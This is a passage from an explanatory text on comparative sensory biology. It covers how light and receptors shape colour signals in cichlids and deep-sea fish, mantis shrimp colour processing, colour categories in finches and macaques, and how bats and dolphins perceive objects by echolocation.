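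To work out how a signal looks in a particular light, biologists add the object's surface to the formula for receptor catch:

*qᵢ = ∫ I(λ) R(λ) Sᵢ(λ) dλ*

*I(λ)* is now the light that falls on the object, and *R(λ)* is the share of it the object reflects. *Sᵢ(λ)* is the receptor's sensitivity, as before.

Suppose a red fish reflects 10% of green light and 60% of red light, and the grey rock behind it reflects 20% of both. The viewer's green receptor has a sensitivity of 0.8 to green light and 0.1 to red. The viewer's red receptor has a sensitivity of 0.6 to green and 0.5 to red. If 100 units of each colour fall on the fish, the green receptor catches 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 from the green light and 100 × 0.6 × 0.1 from the red, a total of 14 units. The table gives the other catches and the colour distance between fish and rock if the noise in each receptor channel is 0.05.

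| Light | Catch from the fish (green, red receptor) | Catch from the rock (green, red receptor) | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units of green, 100 of red | 14, 36 | 18, 22 | 10.5 |
| 100 units of green, no red | 8, 6 | 16, 12 | 0 |

In the first light, the fish's colour differs from the rock's by more than ten times the predicted threshold. In the second, the fish sends each receptor exactly half as much light as the rock does, so it looks like a darker patch of the same colour. A male would gain nothing from this colouring at a depth where no red light remained, and better receptors wouldn't help the females there, because they would have no red light to detect.

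### Red and blue cichlids

The best-known evidence for sensory drive comes from cichlids, a family of fish that has split into hundreds of species in the lakes of East Africa. In Lake Victoria, *Pundamilia pundamilia* males are blue-grey and *Pundamilia nyererei* males are orange-red on the back, while females of both species are yellow-grey. Similar pairs live around several rocky islands. At one site, the blue species stays within 2 metres of the surface and the red species goes down to 5 metres, where there is very little blue light (Wright, van Eijk and colleagues, 2019, *Testing sensory drive speciation in cichlid fish*).

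The two species also tend to carry different versions of an opsin gene, which codes for the protein part of the light-sensitive pigment that responds to long wavelengths. The versions differ by only three amino acids, but this shifts the pigment's peak sensitivity from 544 nanometres in the blue species to 559 in the red one. In behavioural tests, the red species is more sensitive to red light and the blue species to blue light. Females usually prefer males of their own species' colour.

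A team led by the biologist Ole Seehausen showed how these differences vary together from island to island, as described in *New species thanks to different ways of seeing* (2008), a release from the Swiss water research institute Eawag. The pattern in the opsin gene's DNA pointed to natural selection rather than chance. Separate red and blue species lived where the water was fairly clear and the light changed gradually with depth. An intermediate form was more common where the water was so murky that the light changed drastically within a few metres. Pollution and soil runoff have made much of the lake murkier, and Eawag suggests that merging species help explain why the number of cichlid species fell from more than 500 to about 250 in 25 years.

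This is stronger evidence for local tuning than the bee's receptors provide. The two species are close relatives in the same lake, so ancestry can't easily explain why their pigments differ in the direction expected from the light. It is less clear that the pigments cause the females' preferences. Seehausen told The Scientist that crossbred females with either version of the gene showed no preference between red and blue males in the laboratory, which suggests that the opsin genes alone are not enough to produce a preference.

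Wright and colleagues tested the link by raising both species and their hybrids in light that imitated either shallow or deep water. Females raised in shallow-water light preferred blue males, and those raised in deep-water light tended to prefer red ones. Fish raised in deep-water light also made more of the long-wavelength opsin and less of a blue-sensitive one. But among the 25 females with data on both preference and opsins, differences in opsin production didn't explain the preferences. The blue species also makes more of the long-wavelength opsin than the red species, in the laboratory and in the lake, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

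The version of the gene predicted females' preferences somewhat better. In shallow-water light, females with two copies of the 544-nanometre version preferred blue males, and those with two copies of the 559-nanometre version preferred red males. The difference disappeared in deep-water light and was significant for only one of two courtship displays. All the females with two copies of the 559-nanometre version belonged to the red species, so other genes could be responsible.

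The cichlid experiments measure sensitivity and mate choice, so they don't show whether the two species group colours differently.

### Where receptors and light do not match

Sensory drive seems to explain less in Lake Malawi, which also has a great variety of cichlids. Smith, van Staaden and Carleton (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Role of Sensory Drive*, point out that the shallow habitats with the most species have bright, broad-spectrum light, which constrains vision little. The fish there still differ widely in visual sensitivity and in male courtship signals. Receptors can therefore diverge without a matching difference in light, which weakens the evidence for sensory drive from a match in a single lake.

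Cottoid fish have spread relatively recently through Lake Baikal in Siberia, which is up to 1,600 metres deep. The deeper a species lives, the shorter the wavelength that its visual pigments absorb best. This looks like a match to the bluer light at depth, but *Modulation of thermal noise and spectral sensitivity in Lake Baikal cottoid fish* suggests another benefit. Heat alone sometimes makes a pigment molecule change shape, and the receptor then responds as if a photon had arrived. Calculations for the Baikal fish linked shorter peak wavelengths to fewer of these false signals. In near-darkness, reducing false signals could matter as much as catching more light.

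Small crustaceans called amphipods have adapted to the same lake differently. In *The diversity of opsins in Lake Baikal amphipods*, Drozdova, Kizenko and colleagues (2021) found that species in both groups that colonized the lake had stopped using their middle-wavelength opsins. They instead had up to five long-wavelength opsins, with fewer in species that live deeper. Some of these opsins have changes typical of middle-wavelength ones, so they may not absorb the wavelengths their names suggest. Even so, the lake's fish and amphipods have different sets of pigments, so light alone doesn't determine which receptors evolve.

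The deep sea has little light apart from a narrow band of blue and the glow that animals produce, which is usually at similar wavelengths, so one pigment might seem enough. *Visual tuning in the flashlight fish Anomalops katoptron* describes the sensitivity hypothesis, which holds that marine animals' receptors should be most sensitive between 450 and 500 nanometres, to catch as much of this light as possible. Most vertebrates have a single pigment in their rods, the cells for vision in dim light.

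Zuzana Musilova and colleagues reported in 2019 that the silver spinyfin, a deep-sea fish, has 38 genes for rod opsins, an expansion that *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision* calls unprecedented. Larvae use up to seven of the genes and adults up to 14. Together, the fish's pigments cover the daylight that remains at depth and the range of colours that glowing animals produce, so it might be able to see colour where other vertebrates see only light and dark. Lanternfishes and another deep-sea family also use several rod opsins, according to *Behavioural red-light sensitivity in fish according to the optomotor response*.

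The genes show only that this is possible, because the spinyfin would also have to keep the pigments in separate rods and compare their signals. Many deep-sea fish have 2 to 28 layers of rods in the retina, which could also help because the upper layers filter the light that reaches the lower ones. *Multiple rod layers increase the speed and sensitivity of vision* notes that the layers might allow colour vision in dim light, but might simply catch more photons.

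### Twelve receptor types in mantis shrimps

Mantis shrimps are crustaceans that live mostly on coral reefs. In a typical species, a band of six rows of light-sensing units divides the eye. The top four rows analyse colour, and each contains three stacked receptors: one for ultraviolet, one for shorter visible wavelengths and one for longer ones. Cronin, Porter and colleagues (2022) describe these twelve receptor types in *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans*. The other two rows detect polarized light. The animal scans the whole band across whatever it is looking at.

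If a mantis shrimp's brain finely compared the signals from all twelve types of colour receptor, it should be able to distinguish colours that look identical to every other animal. Nobody has found a good reason for it to do so. According to *Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022), an animal that compares receptor types in the usual way needs only about four to extract almost all the colour information in its surroundings.

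Hanne Thoen and colleagues published an experiment in 2014 that tested how well a small mantis shrimp, *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, tells colours apart. They showed each animal the ends of two optical fibres glowing in different colours and gave it food if it attacked the colour it had learned, as Yong (2014) describes in *The Mantis Shrimp Sees Like A Satellite*. They tested ten trained colours, with four to seven animals for each, and the other colour differed from the trained one by 5 to 100 nanometres in wavelength. The animals chose correctly up to 80% of the time when the difference was 50–100 nanometres. Below 25 nanometres, their success fell to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing (Popular Science's *Mantis Shrimp Vision Is Not As Mindblowing As You’ve Been Told* reports these figures).

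The exact limit depended on the part of the spectrum. A student journal, Grey Matters, puts it between 12 and 25 nanometres, while Wang and Marshall (2025), in *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system*, give 15–25. They also list the limits for other animals:

| Animal | Receptor types used for colour | Smallest difference in wavelength it can detect |
|---|---|---|
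| Mantis shrimp (*Haptosquilla trispinosa*) | 12 | 15–25 nm |
| Honeybee | 3 | 5–20 nm |
| Goldfish | 4 | 3–20 nm |
| Human | 3 | 1–8 nm |
| Swallowtail butterfly (*Papilio xuthus*) | 4 | Less than 1 to 15 nm |

The mantis shrimp has the most receptor types but the coarsest colour discrimination. The butterfly has up to eight receptor types but uses only four to tell wavelengths apart. The number of receptor types limits how many dimensions an animal's colour space can have, but it doesn't determine the distances between colours in that space, and the animal may not use every dimension.

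The mantis shrimps made mistakes on at least a fifth of trials even with very different colours, so some of their errors may have come from learning the task imperfectly or not always trying. But their accuracy fell as the colours became more alike, and humans easily distinguish many of the colours that the animals confused.

### Reading receptors without comparing them

Most animals with colour vision, including bees, compare receptor types through opponent coding. Thoen and colleagues proposed that mantis shrimps skip this comparison and send the pattern of activity across all twelve receptor types straight to the brain. The brain would then recognize a colour by its pattern, as a supermarket scanner recognizes a barcode. Their abstract calls this "color recognition rather than discrimination" (reprinted in Yirka, 2014, *Study finds mantis shrimp process vision differently than other organisms*).

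This could save time, because the signals would pass through fewer nerve cells, and a mantis shrimp often has only an instant to strike. It could also require less brain tissue. In *A new form of colour vision in mantis shrimp?*, Thoen, How and colleagues (2019) argue that comparing all twelve types would need complex wiring that nobody has found, and that the animal's brain is too small for it. The proposal was tentative from the start. Justin Marshall, who led the study, told Yong that he didn't know what the animals were doing instead of comparing receptors.

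Skipping the comparison between receptors explains mantis shrimps' poor colour discrimination only if the brain also reads the pattern of receptor responses coarsely. The pattern across the twelve receptor types contains all the information that a comparison would use, so a brain that read it precisely could still tell very similar colours apart. *Evolution of neural computations* (Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues, 2014) sets out the simplest version of the proposal, in which the animal registers only which receptor type is responding most strongly.

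A rough calculation suggests that this version could produce thresholds of about the right size. Twelve receptor types spread evenly over 400 nanometres would have peaks roughly 35 nanometres apart. A colour at the peak of one type would have to change by about 17 nanometres before a neighbouring type responded more strongly. Thoen and colleagues found an average threshold of about 18 nanometres.

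Zaidi and colleagues also argue that primates may do something similar further along in the brain. They took the measured colour preferences of 279 nerve cells in a macaque's visual cortex and simulated how the cells would respond to 45 colours. Picking the colour preferred by the most active cell identified the colours fairly accurately, but averaging the cells that shared a preference worked much better. This could explain why the same method would give people finer discrimination than mantis shrimps, since the primate cortex has millions of such cells and mantis shrimps have only twelve types of receptor. The simulation shows that a primate brain could read colour in this way, but doesn't test whether it does.

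### Evidence that mantis shrimps compare receptors

If mantis shrimps recognised colours only by a coarse pattern of which receptor types respond, they should confuse pale colours with grey, because both excite all the receptor types to a similar extent. In a 1996 experiment, a larger species did fail to tell pale blue from grey. Streets and colleagues repeated the test with *Haptosquilla trispinosa*, using strong and pale versions of red, orange, green and blue. The animals learned to distinguish all eight colours from grey, and did better with pale red and blue than with the strong versions.

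The earlier failure may have been an effect of captivity. Streets and colleagues found that animals could distinguish strong colours from grey during their first ten weeks under artificial light, but did no better than chance in the next ten. Mantis shrimps can adjust their receptors to the light around them, and these animals may have done so. Their diet might also have lacked the carotenoids they need for the coloured filters in their eyes, or they may have lost interest in the task. Whatever the cause, the similarity space measured in an experiment can depend on how long the animal has lived in a tank.

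Wang and Marshall put coloured filters over the tanks. A grey object under red light reflects mostly red, so it should excite mostly the same receptors as a red object. An animal that registered only the most active receptor type should confuse the two, while one that compared receptor types might not. The animals had to choose a coloured cable tie over two grey ones of varying brightness, so guessing would be correct 33% of the time. Animals trained on red chose correctly 75% of the time in natural light and 74% in red light. Those trained on green chose correctly 71% of the time in natural light and 76% in green light.

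Animals trained on blue fell from 76% to 40% in blue light, which was not significantly better than guessing. Wang and Marshall calculated that blue and grey differed much less under their filter than red and grey or green and grey. The species also uses blue markings in courtship, so the animals may have been reluctant to treat blue as food. Only four animals completed the blue test, and 20 of the 69 that began training were reliable enough to include in the results.

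The red and green results are strong evidence against the simplest version of the barcode idea. They are weaker evidence against a version in which the brain reads the whole pattern in more detail, because red and grey objects in red light still excite the receptors in slightly different proportions.

Anatomy is a separate reason to expect that mantis shrimps compare signals from different receptors. In each colour row, the two receptors for visible light send their signals to different layers of the same small processing unit. Other crustaceans use nearly the same wiring to compare horizontally and vertically polarized light. Each row could therefore work like a dichromat's eye, but over only part of the spectrum. Streets and colleagues also mention connections between rows, but nobody has recorded enough from these nerve cells to know what they do.

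The discrimination data also fit this arrangement. Animals that compare receptor types, such as bees, usually discriminate best at wavelengths between the peaks of two types. Eight of the mantis shrimp's receptor types cover visible light, so comparing each with its neighbours should give seven regions of best discrimination. Registering only the most active type should also give seven, one at each border between types. Thoen's data show four, which line up with the four rows. Wang and Marshall conclude that the animals probably combine the two methods, comparing receptors within each row and then reading the four results as a coarse pattern.

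### Counting receptors

Mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor, but their eyes can contain many more opsins. In *Spectral tuning and signaling of diverse and far red–sensitive rhodopsins* (2026), Brouillon, Pushkarev and colleagues studied the pigments of a Caribbean mantis shrimp, *Neogonodactylus oerstedii*, whose eyes contain the products of 33 different opsin genes. They made 17 of the pigments in cultured cells. Most of the long-wavelength ones absorbed green light best, but three peaked at 592, 607 and 615 nanometres, which is unusually far into the red for an animal.

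Several of these pigments often occur in the same layer of the eye, so there are more pigments than receptor types. Coloured filters above the receptors change the light that reaches them. In one layer, the filters should move the 607-nanometre pigment's peak sensitivity to 687 nanometres, but leave it with only about 2.5% of its original sensitivity. This layer is probably useful only in bright light. If so, the animal's colour space may change with the time of day, and a list of its opsin genes would not show this.

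A mantis shrimp may also see a difference in colour but give it little weight. Patel, Khil and colleagues (2021), in *Mantis shrimp identify an object by its shape rather than its color*, trained the same Caribbean species to find food behind a target such as a red triangle, then offered a choice between a green triangle and a red rectangle. The animals tended to choose the target with the trained shape, although the result fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.054). When both targets had the trained shape but different colours, the animals did not reliably choose the trained colour.

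Other experiments show that mantis shrimps can learn to recognise red and green, so the animals had probably relied on shape during training and learned little about colour. In this task, they seem to have treated a green triangle as more similar to a red triangle than a red rectangle was, despite the many structures for detecting colour in their eyes. Patel and colleagues think relying on shape makes sense under water, where an object's colour changes with distance and depth but its shape stays the same.

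## Colour categories in finches, monkeys and other animals

People see bands in a rainbow, although the wavelength of its light changes smoothly. Other animals may also divide colours into groups. An animal's receptors alone don't determine whether it does this or where the divisions fall, so two species with almost the same eyes could still have different similarity spaces.

### Sorting and categorical perception

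Pigeons sort colours quite consistently. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which pigeons learned to match colours to one of three samples. The researchers showed them new colours and noted where along the spectrum the birds switched from one sample to the next. When they repeated this with different training colours, the switching points stayed in nearly the same places. If the pigeons had chosen the nearest sample on an even scale, the points should have moved with the samples. Chicks and goldfish also seem to have stable boundaries.

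An animal has categorical perception if it discriminates two stimuli from different categories better than two equally different stimuli from the same category. Sorting colours into groups isn't enough to show this, because colours in the same group may not look more alike to the animal. A person can sort coins by country, for example, without finding two coins from the same country any harder to tell apart.

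An animal has to pass two tests to show that it perceives colours in categories. In the labelling test, the experimenter compares the colour at one end of a range with each of the others in turn. The animal's success should jump at some point, and the jump should be in the same place when the experimenter starts from the other end. In the discrimination test, the experimenter uses pairs of colours that are equally far apart, and the animal should do best with pairs that straddle the boundary.

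Psychologists first described categorical perception in speech and thought that only animals with language had it. *Categorical perception in animal communication and decision-making* (Green, Brandley and Nowicki, 2020) reviews later evidence for it in many kinds of animals. Crickets, for example, divide sound frequencies into those of other crickets and those of predators.

### Zebra finches and beak colour

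Male zebra finches' beaks range from light orange to dark red. Redder males tend to have stronger immune responses, and females prefer them. Caves, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, chose eight paper colours spanning this range, numbered from 1 (reddest) to 8 (most orange). Neighbouring colours were on average 3.6 ΔS apart, where ΔS is the colour distance predicted from receptor responses and noise.

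The researchers tested 26 females on a grid with six wells covered by discs. Two discs had halves of different colours and hid millet seeds. The other four were each a single colour, two in each of the two colours, and hid nothing. A bird passed a trial if it flipped both two-coloured discs before any of the others. There are 15 ways to pick two discs out of six, so a bird that couldn't see the difference between the halves would pass about one trial in 15.

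In the labelling test, the birds' pass rate rose most between colours 5 and 6, whether they were compared with colour 1 or colour 8. Birds were 31% more likely to pass with colours 1 and 6 than with 1 and 5, and 34% more likely with 8 and 5 than with 8 and 6. Crossing this boundary helped the birds about as much as an extra 10.5 units of ΔS, or roughly three steps along the range.

The discrimination test gave the same boundary. For pairs two steps apart, the pass rate averaged 26 percentage points higher when the pair crossed the boundary. Birds could still tell apart colours on the same side, particularly when the colours were further apart.

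Colour 6 is also much brighter than colour 5. A zebra finch's double cones should catch 58% more light from it, while colours 1 to 5 differ from one another by 17% at most. The researchers accepted the jump in brightness because they were copying real beaks, which also vary in brightness. Beaks get their colour from pigments called carotenoids, and *The carotenoid redshift* (2023) explains that hue, saturation and brightness are closely linked in carotenoid colours.

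To test the effect of brightness alone, Caves and colleagues gave 18 birds greys that matched the eight colours in brightness. The birds did better when two greys differed more, so they do use brightness. Colour 7 is 49% brighter than colour 6, and with greys the birds did relatively well on both the step from 5 to 6 and the step from 6 to 7. With coloured discs, however, the step from 5 to 6 stood out. The birds also passed more often with colours 4 and 6 than with 6 and 8, although the two pairs have similar brightness contrast.

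Brightness therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, but it may explain part of it. It was so closely correlated with crossing the boundary that the researchers couldn't include both in one statistical model.

### A boundary between blue and green

In *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges* (2019), Zipple, Caves and colleagues give stronger evidence that brightness isn't needed. They retrained 17 of the zebra finches on seven about equally bright colours from blue to green, a range in which the species has no known signals.

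The labelling test suggested two boundaries, one between colours 2 and 3 and another between 4 and 5. The discrimination test supported only the first. The pass rate for neighbouring colours was 24 percentage points higher across the first boundary than elsewhere, and 6 points higher across the second, a non-significant difference. Zipple and colleagues then combined all their trials to estimate how much each step added to the pass rate, and did the same for the earlier orange-red data. The colour numbers refer to different colours in the two ranges.

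| Step between colours | Red to orange (percentage points) | Blue to green (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 5 | 3 |
| 2–3 | 4 | 29 |
| 3–4 | 7 | 13 |
| 4–5 | 9 | 20 |
| 5–6 | 25 | 11 |
| 6–7 | 12 | 0 |
| 7–8 | 2 | (no eighth colour) |

The orange-red boundary is more distinct than the blue-green one, since its largest step had about twice the effect of the next largest, compared with 1.5 times for blue-green. Selection for judging beaks could have sharpened it, but so could the extra brightness differences or the fact that bark, dead leaves and fruit vary more in the long wavelengths they reflect than in the short ones.

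Errors in ΔS, like those in the triggerfish experiment, could also produce an apparent boundary. In the blue-green range, one step added 29 points and another added nothing, though the model predicted steps of roughly similar size.

Davis, Zipple and colleagues (2022), in *Influence of visual background on discrimination of signal-relevant colours in zebra finches*, tested ten birds with six of the beak colours on black, grey and white grids. The birds found similar colours harder to tell apart when the discs differed strongly in brightness from the grid, a contrast that ΔS doesn't take into account. The original experiment used only a grey grid, and Davis and colleagues didn't test for a category boundary, so it is unclear whether the boundary between colours 5 and 6 would stay in place on black or white.

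### Bengalese finches as a test of local tuning

If zebra finches evolved the orange-red boundary because it helped them judge beaks, a related species without orange or red beaks might lack it. In *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, Caves, Green and colleagues (2020) gave the same task, with the same eight colours, to ten female Bengalese finches, a species that is black, brown and white.

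The Bengalese finches failed the labelling test because the largest jump in their success came between colours 3 and 4 when the test started from colour 1, but between colours 6 and 5 when it started from colour 8. Brightness contrast predicted their success better than the zebra finches' boundary did. The boundary was the better predictor for zebra finches, although only slightly for neighbouring colours.

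The smaller number of birds probably doesn't explain the difference. When the researchers drew random groups of ten from the original 26 zebra finches, the step from 5 to 6 had the largest effect in 994 of 1,000 draws.

The comparison also helps with the problem of brightness. In 2019 Trevor Price and colleagues pointed out that a model based on brightness contrast nearly matched the zebra finch results for colours two steps apart. The model fits the Bengalese finch results even better. It fails for zebra finches mainly near the boundary. For example, zebra finches did no better with colours 6 and 8, which differ clearly in brightness, than with redder pairs that hardly differ in brightness.

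Caves and colleagues also tested both species on a second set of colours in which brightness didn't rise steadily from red to orange. They used the results to predict how often birds would pass with the original colours, given the differences in colour and brightness. For Bengalese finches, the predictions worked fairly well on all pairs. For zebra finches, they explained 92% of the variation among pairs that crossed the boundary but only 19% among pairs that didn't. The zebra finches usually did better than predicted across the boundary and worse within a category. The evidence that the boundary changed the relationship between predicted and actual pass rates was modest, though (P = 0.04).

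Bengalese and zebra finches probably have very similar colour receptors, since receptors vary little within their family. Nobody had measured the Bengalese finch's, so the researchers used values from the zebra finch. Small differences in the eye may still matter. Zebra finches with more carotenoid in the oil droplets of their cones were better at telling apart colours across the category boundary, but not colours within a category. Carotenoid levels accounted for less than 20% of the differences between birds.

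Local tuning predicts this result, but two species are too few to show that signals caused the difference. Another difference between them, such as domestication, could be responsible. People bred the Bengalese finch from the white-rumped munia within the past 250 years. Breeding didn't remove orange or red signals, because the munia has none either, but it could have changed the birds' perception or how they approach a task.

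Experience might also explain the difference between the species. Zebra finches grow up among red and orange beaks, and Bengalese finches usually don't. Caves and colleagues suggest testing whether Bengalese finches develop a boundary if they see these colours when young. If they did, selection might have produced the same ability to form categories in both species, with experience determining the boundaries.

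The zebra finches' blue-green boundary has no known use, so it is harder to explain by local tuning. Bengalese finches could be tested on the same blues and greens. If they had that boundary but not the orange-red one, beak signals would be a more convincing explanation for the orange-red boundary. If they had neither, the two species might differ in whether they form colour categories at all.

### Macaques and unevenly spaced colours

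Macaques allow a closer comparison with people because they have almost the same cones and similar colour thresholds. If vision alone produced human colour categories, macaques should have them too. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The origin of color categories*, using four male rhesus macaques and 64 colours of equal brightness and saturation from around the hue circle.

In each trial, a monkey saw one colour for three-quarters of a second. After a short delay, it saw four colours and got a reward for looking at the one that matched the first exactly. Four monkeys completed 209,456 trials in total. The researchers were mainly interested in the mistakes, because a colour category should bias them towards its centre. A monkey with a category centred on green, for example, should tend to remember a yellowish green as greener than it was.

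The monkeys' mistakes did lean towards two colours, a peach and a teal. In similar tasks, people's mistakes lean towards pink, orange, green and blue. But mistakes can also lean towards certain colours without categories if the colours are unevenly spaced. If the colours on one side of a target are more closely packed, more of them are easy to confuse with the target, so mistakes lean that way. The researchers had spaced the colours evenly on a standard scale based on human vision, which may not be truly even for either species.

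Suppose A and B are neighbouring colours, and B is closer to the centre of a category. If categories cause the monkey's errors, it should mistake A for B more often than B for A. If the two colours are simply too close together to tell apart, it should make both errors equally often.

Garside and colleagues built one model for each explanation, both with the same number of adjustable values, and a simpler model that included neither explanation. The table gives each model's BIC, a score that penalises extra adjustable values. Lower scores are better, but they can be compared only within a column. The researchers calculated the human scores by reanalysing data from an earlier experiment.

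| Model | Macaques | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| No categories, even spacing | 199,416 | 76,577 |
| Categories | 198,616 | 76,191 |
| Uneven spacing | 197,402 | 76,912 |

Uneven spacing explained the macaques' results best, so the macaques showed no sign of shared colour categories. Categories explained the humans' results best, but uneven spacing probably affected people too, since it did better than the simplest model on a measure with a lighter penalty.

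One monkey did have a private category, for pea green. It mistook nearby colours for pea green more often than the reverse, although uneven spacing explained its results as a whole better than categories did. The pea-green category suggests that the method could have found shared categories if there had been any, and that a monkey can form a colour category without language. But this monkey had a small lesion in its visual cortex, so it would be good to see a clear private category in another monkey.

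The comparison with people is inexact because most of the human data came from a task in which people chose from a continuous ring of colours and got no feedback, while the monkeys were rewarded only for exact matches. The rewards might have discouraged the monkeys from using categories, though one monkey still showed a category. Garside and colleagues also gave people the four-choice task and found a pattern similar to the earlier human results, but they had too little data from each person for a full analysis.

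The finch experiments can't separate categories from uneven spacing in the same way. A finch's failure to find the two-coloured discs shows that it didn't tell their halves apart, but it doesn't show which colour the finch would mistake for the other.

### Earlier evidence for innate categories

An experiment published in 1979 found that macaques divide colours much as people do, which suggested that the categories were innate. According to Garside and colleagues, the experimenters chose colours by wavelength and inadvertently made pairs from different categories easier to tell apart than pairs from the same one. A later study found a boundary between blue and green in humans but not in baboons. That study covered only a small part of the colour range, so the baboons could have had boundaries elsewhere.

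Uneven spacing might also explain why pigeons switched between samples at the same points, if neighbouring colours there looked unusually different to them. *Corvids optimize working memory by categorizing continuous stimuli* (2023) reports that two jackdaws remembered 64 colours as if the colours clustered around certain hues, with similar clusters in both birds. But it notes that the effects of how the display produced colours could be hard to distinguish from a general tendency to categorize.

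Human infants seem to group colours before they can talk, and their groups may follow the way the retina compares signals from its cones. This is probably the best evidence that human colour categories have an innate basis. It is not decisive, because the infants tested were at least several months old and had already seen coloured toys and clothes and spent time with people who treat some colours as alike.

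### What similar eyes fix

Macaques and people seem to perceive hues in the same order because their eyes are similar. Both tend to confuse colours with their neighbours on the hue circle. Their similar eyes may also explain why both species' mistakes are biased away from the colours at the two ends of the scale on which the visual system compares short-wavelength cones with the other two types.

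Discrimination thresholds, the smallest colour differences an animal can detect, don't seem to fix its colour categories. In people, categories matter most for differences much larger than the threshold. Li and Nagai (2024), in *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects*, asked seven people which of two pairs of colours differed more. For large differences, people were especially sensitive at four of the six boundaries between colour names. The effect was weaker for small differences, and earlier studies had found no effect near the threshold. Two species could therefore have the same thresholds and still disagree about which of two large differences is greater.

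The zebra finches' orange-red boundary doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because it also made it easier to distinguish neighbouring colours that the birds could barely tell apart. This could be a real difference between finches and people, or a sign that brightness or uneven spacing between the colours contributed to the boundary.

Garside and colleagues think language is a plausible reason why people share colour categories and macaques don't. Language can't explain a boundary that zebra finches share, but a common task might, since female zebra finches all have to judge beaks. The macaque experiment may have missed a category that comes from a common task, because it used colours of equal brightness and saturation. Such a set contains no good red, which is the colour most likely to matter to macaques when they look at each other's faces.

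## Objects perceived by echo in bats and dolphins

Dolphins and many bats find objects by echolocation, making short sounds and listening to the echoes. They can also see, so researchers can compare two similarity spaces in the same animal, one based on sound and the other on light.

Harley and DeLong, in *Echoic Object Recognition by the Bottlenose Dolphin*, describe a young dolphin, BJ, that learned to match three cylinders. BJ found it hard to tell a grey plastic cylinder from a grey steel one by sight, and from a white plastic one by echo. BJ chose correctly 70–77% of the time using sight or echolocation alone, and 95% of the time using both.

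### What an echo carries

The delay between a call and its echo gives the distance to an object. Sound travels through air at about 343 metres per second, so an echo from 1 metre away returns after about 5.8 milliseconds.

An echo's loudness is harder to interpret. Larger objects return louder echoes, but so do objects that are closer, reflect sound better or face the animal. A bat can use the echo's delay to allow for distance, but a small hard object can still return as loud an echo as a large soft one.

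Width is also difficult to judge by ear. Light from neighbouring points on an object falls on neighbouring receptors in the eye, but the ear's receptors aren't arranged to map space in this way, as described in *Retinofugal Projections Into Visual Brain Structures in the Bat Artibeus planirostris*. Bats seem to judge width partly by the spread of directions from which echoes reach their ears, according to Live Science's *New Picture of Bats' Acoustic Sense Emerges*.

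In nature, wide objects usually return strong echoes. In *Echolocating bats detect but misperceive a multidimensional incongruent acoustic stimulus*, Danilovich and colleagues (2020) blocked a corridor with wide walls that returned weak echoes. The bats crashed into the walls, although their calls suggested that they had detected them. Tel Aviv University's *Why Do Bats Fly into Walls?* explains that bats' perception depends on the combinations of echo features that natural objects typically have, and a wide wall with a weak echo lacks such a combination.

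An echo also contains information about fine depth. Suppose two points on an object reflect sound equally well, and one is 1 centimetre further from the bat. Sound has to cover the extra centimetre twice, so the second echo arrives later by:

*Δt = 2d/c = 0.02/343 ≈ 58 microseconds*

Here *d* is the difference in depth in metres and *c* is the speed of sound. The two echoes overlap and add together. If 58 microseconds is exactly one cycle of a sound wave, the peaks of the two echoes coincide and that frequency gets louder. If it is half a cycle, the peaks of one echo meet the troughs of the other and they cancel out. The missing frequencies, or notches, are at:

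*f = (n + ½)/Δt*, where *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on

The notches are about 17.2 kilohertz apart, starting at 8.6 kilohertz and continuing at 25.7, 42.9, 60.0, 77.2 and so on. Increasing the depth by 1 millimetre moves the notch at 77.2 kilohertz down to 70.2. A bat could therefore detect a tiny change in depth by hearing which frequencies are missing, even if it couldn't hear the two echoes separately.

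*Neural Processing of Naturalistic Echolocation Signals in Bats* (2022) says it is unclear whether bats also work out an object's shape by scanning its edges for sudden jumps in the echo delay. When an object sits close to its background, the delays may differ by less than a millisecond, and the pattern of frequencies might be easier to use.

Sound travels more than four times as fast in water as in air, at about 1,522 metres per second. The same centimetre of depth therefore gives a delay of only 13 microseconds, and only two notches, near 38 and 114 kilohertz, fall within a dolphin's hearing range. Harley and DeLong report that dolphins hear two clicks as separate only if they are at least 264 microseconds apart, or about 20 centimetres of depth. They may hear echoes from closer points as a single sound with a particular pitch.

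### Why things that look alike can sound different

A smooth, flat surface reflects sound as a mirror reflects light. Unless it faces the bat, most of the sound bounces away and the bat may barely detect the surface. Rough surfaces scatter some sound back from many angles, so texture can matter more than outline. Colour doesn't affect the echo, so a red flower and a white one with the same shape and surface should sound identical.

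Sound can also reveal what is inside an object. Two metal cylinders may look the same from outside but have walls of different thickness. *Possible limitations of dolphin echolocation* (Wei, Hoffmann-Kuhnt and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which dolphins detected a 0.23-millimetre difference in wall thickness from 8 metres away.

Harley and DeLong note that echoes from different sides of one object can differ more than echoes from two different objects. A dolphin that judged similarity only by the sound reaching its ears could therefore perceive two views of one object as less alike than views of different objects. To recognize objects, the dolphin has to find something in the echoes that stays the same or changes predictably as an object turns.

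### Flowers that stand out to bats

Some plants make this easier for bats. In Costa Rica, nectar-feeding bats visit the vine *Mucuna holtonii*, whose flowers raise their upper petal when they are ready for pollination. When a bat lands and presses its snout into a fresh flower, the flower bursts open and dusts the bat with pollen. A fresh flower holds about 100 microlitres of nectar and a burst one only 6–10, so bats get more nectar if they can tell them apart.

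Von Helversen and von Helversen (2003), in *Object recognition by echolocation*, filmed the bats and counted 48 landings on 49 fresh flowers, but only one on 42 burst flowers. The raised petal is concave and reflects sound back to a bat anywhere within about 50 degrees of its front. A flat leaf gives a loud echo only when the call hits it head-on. A passing bat therefore hears the petal's echo over many calls in a row, while the loud echoes from leaves are brief.

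The petal's echo also has a distinctive pattern of frequencies. From straight ahead, a fresh flower's echo is strong around 60 and 90 kilohertz but at least 18 decibels weaker around 70. Moving a few degrees to one side can change the pattern completely.

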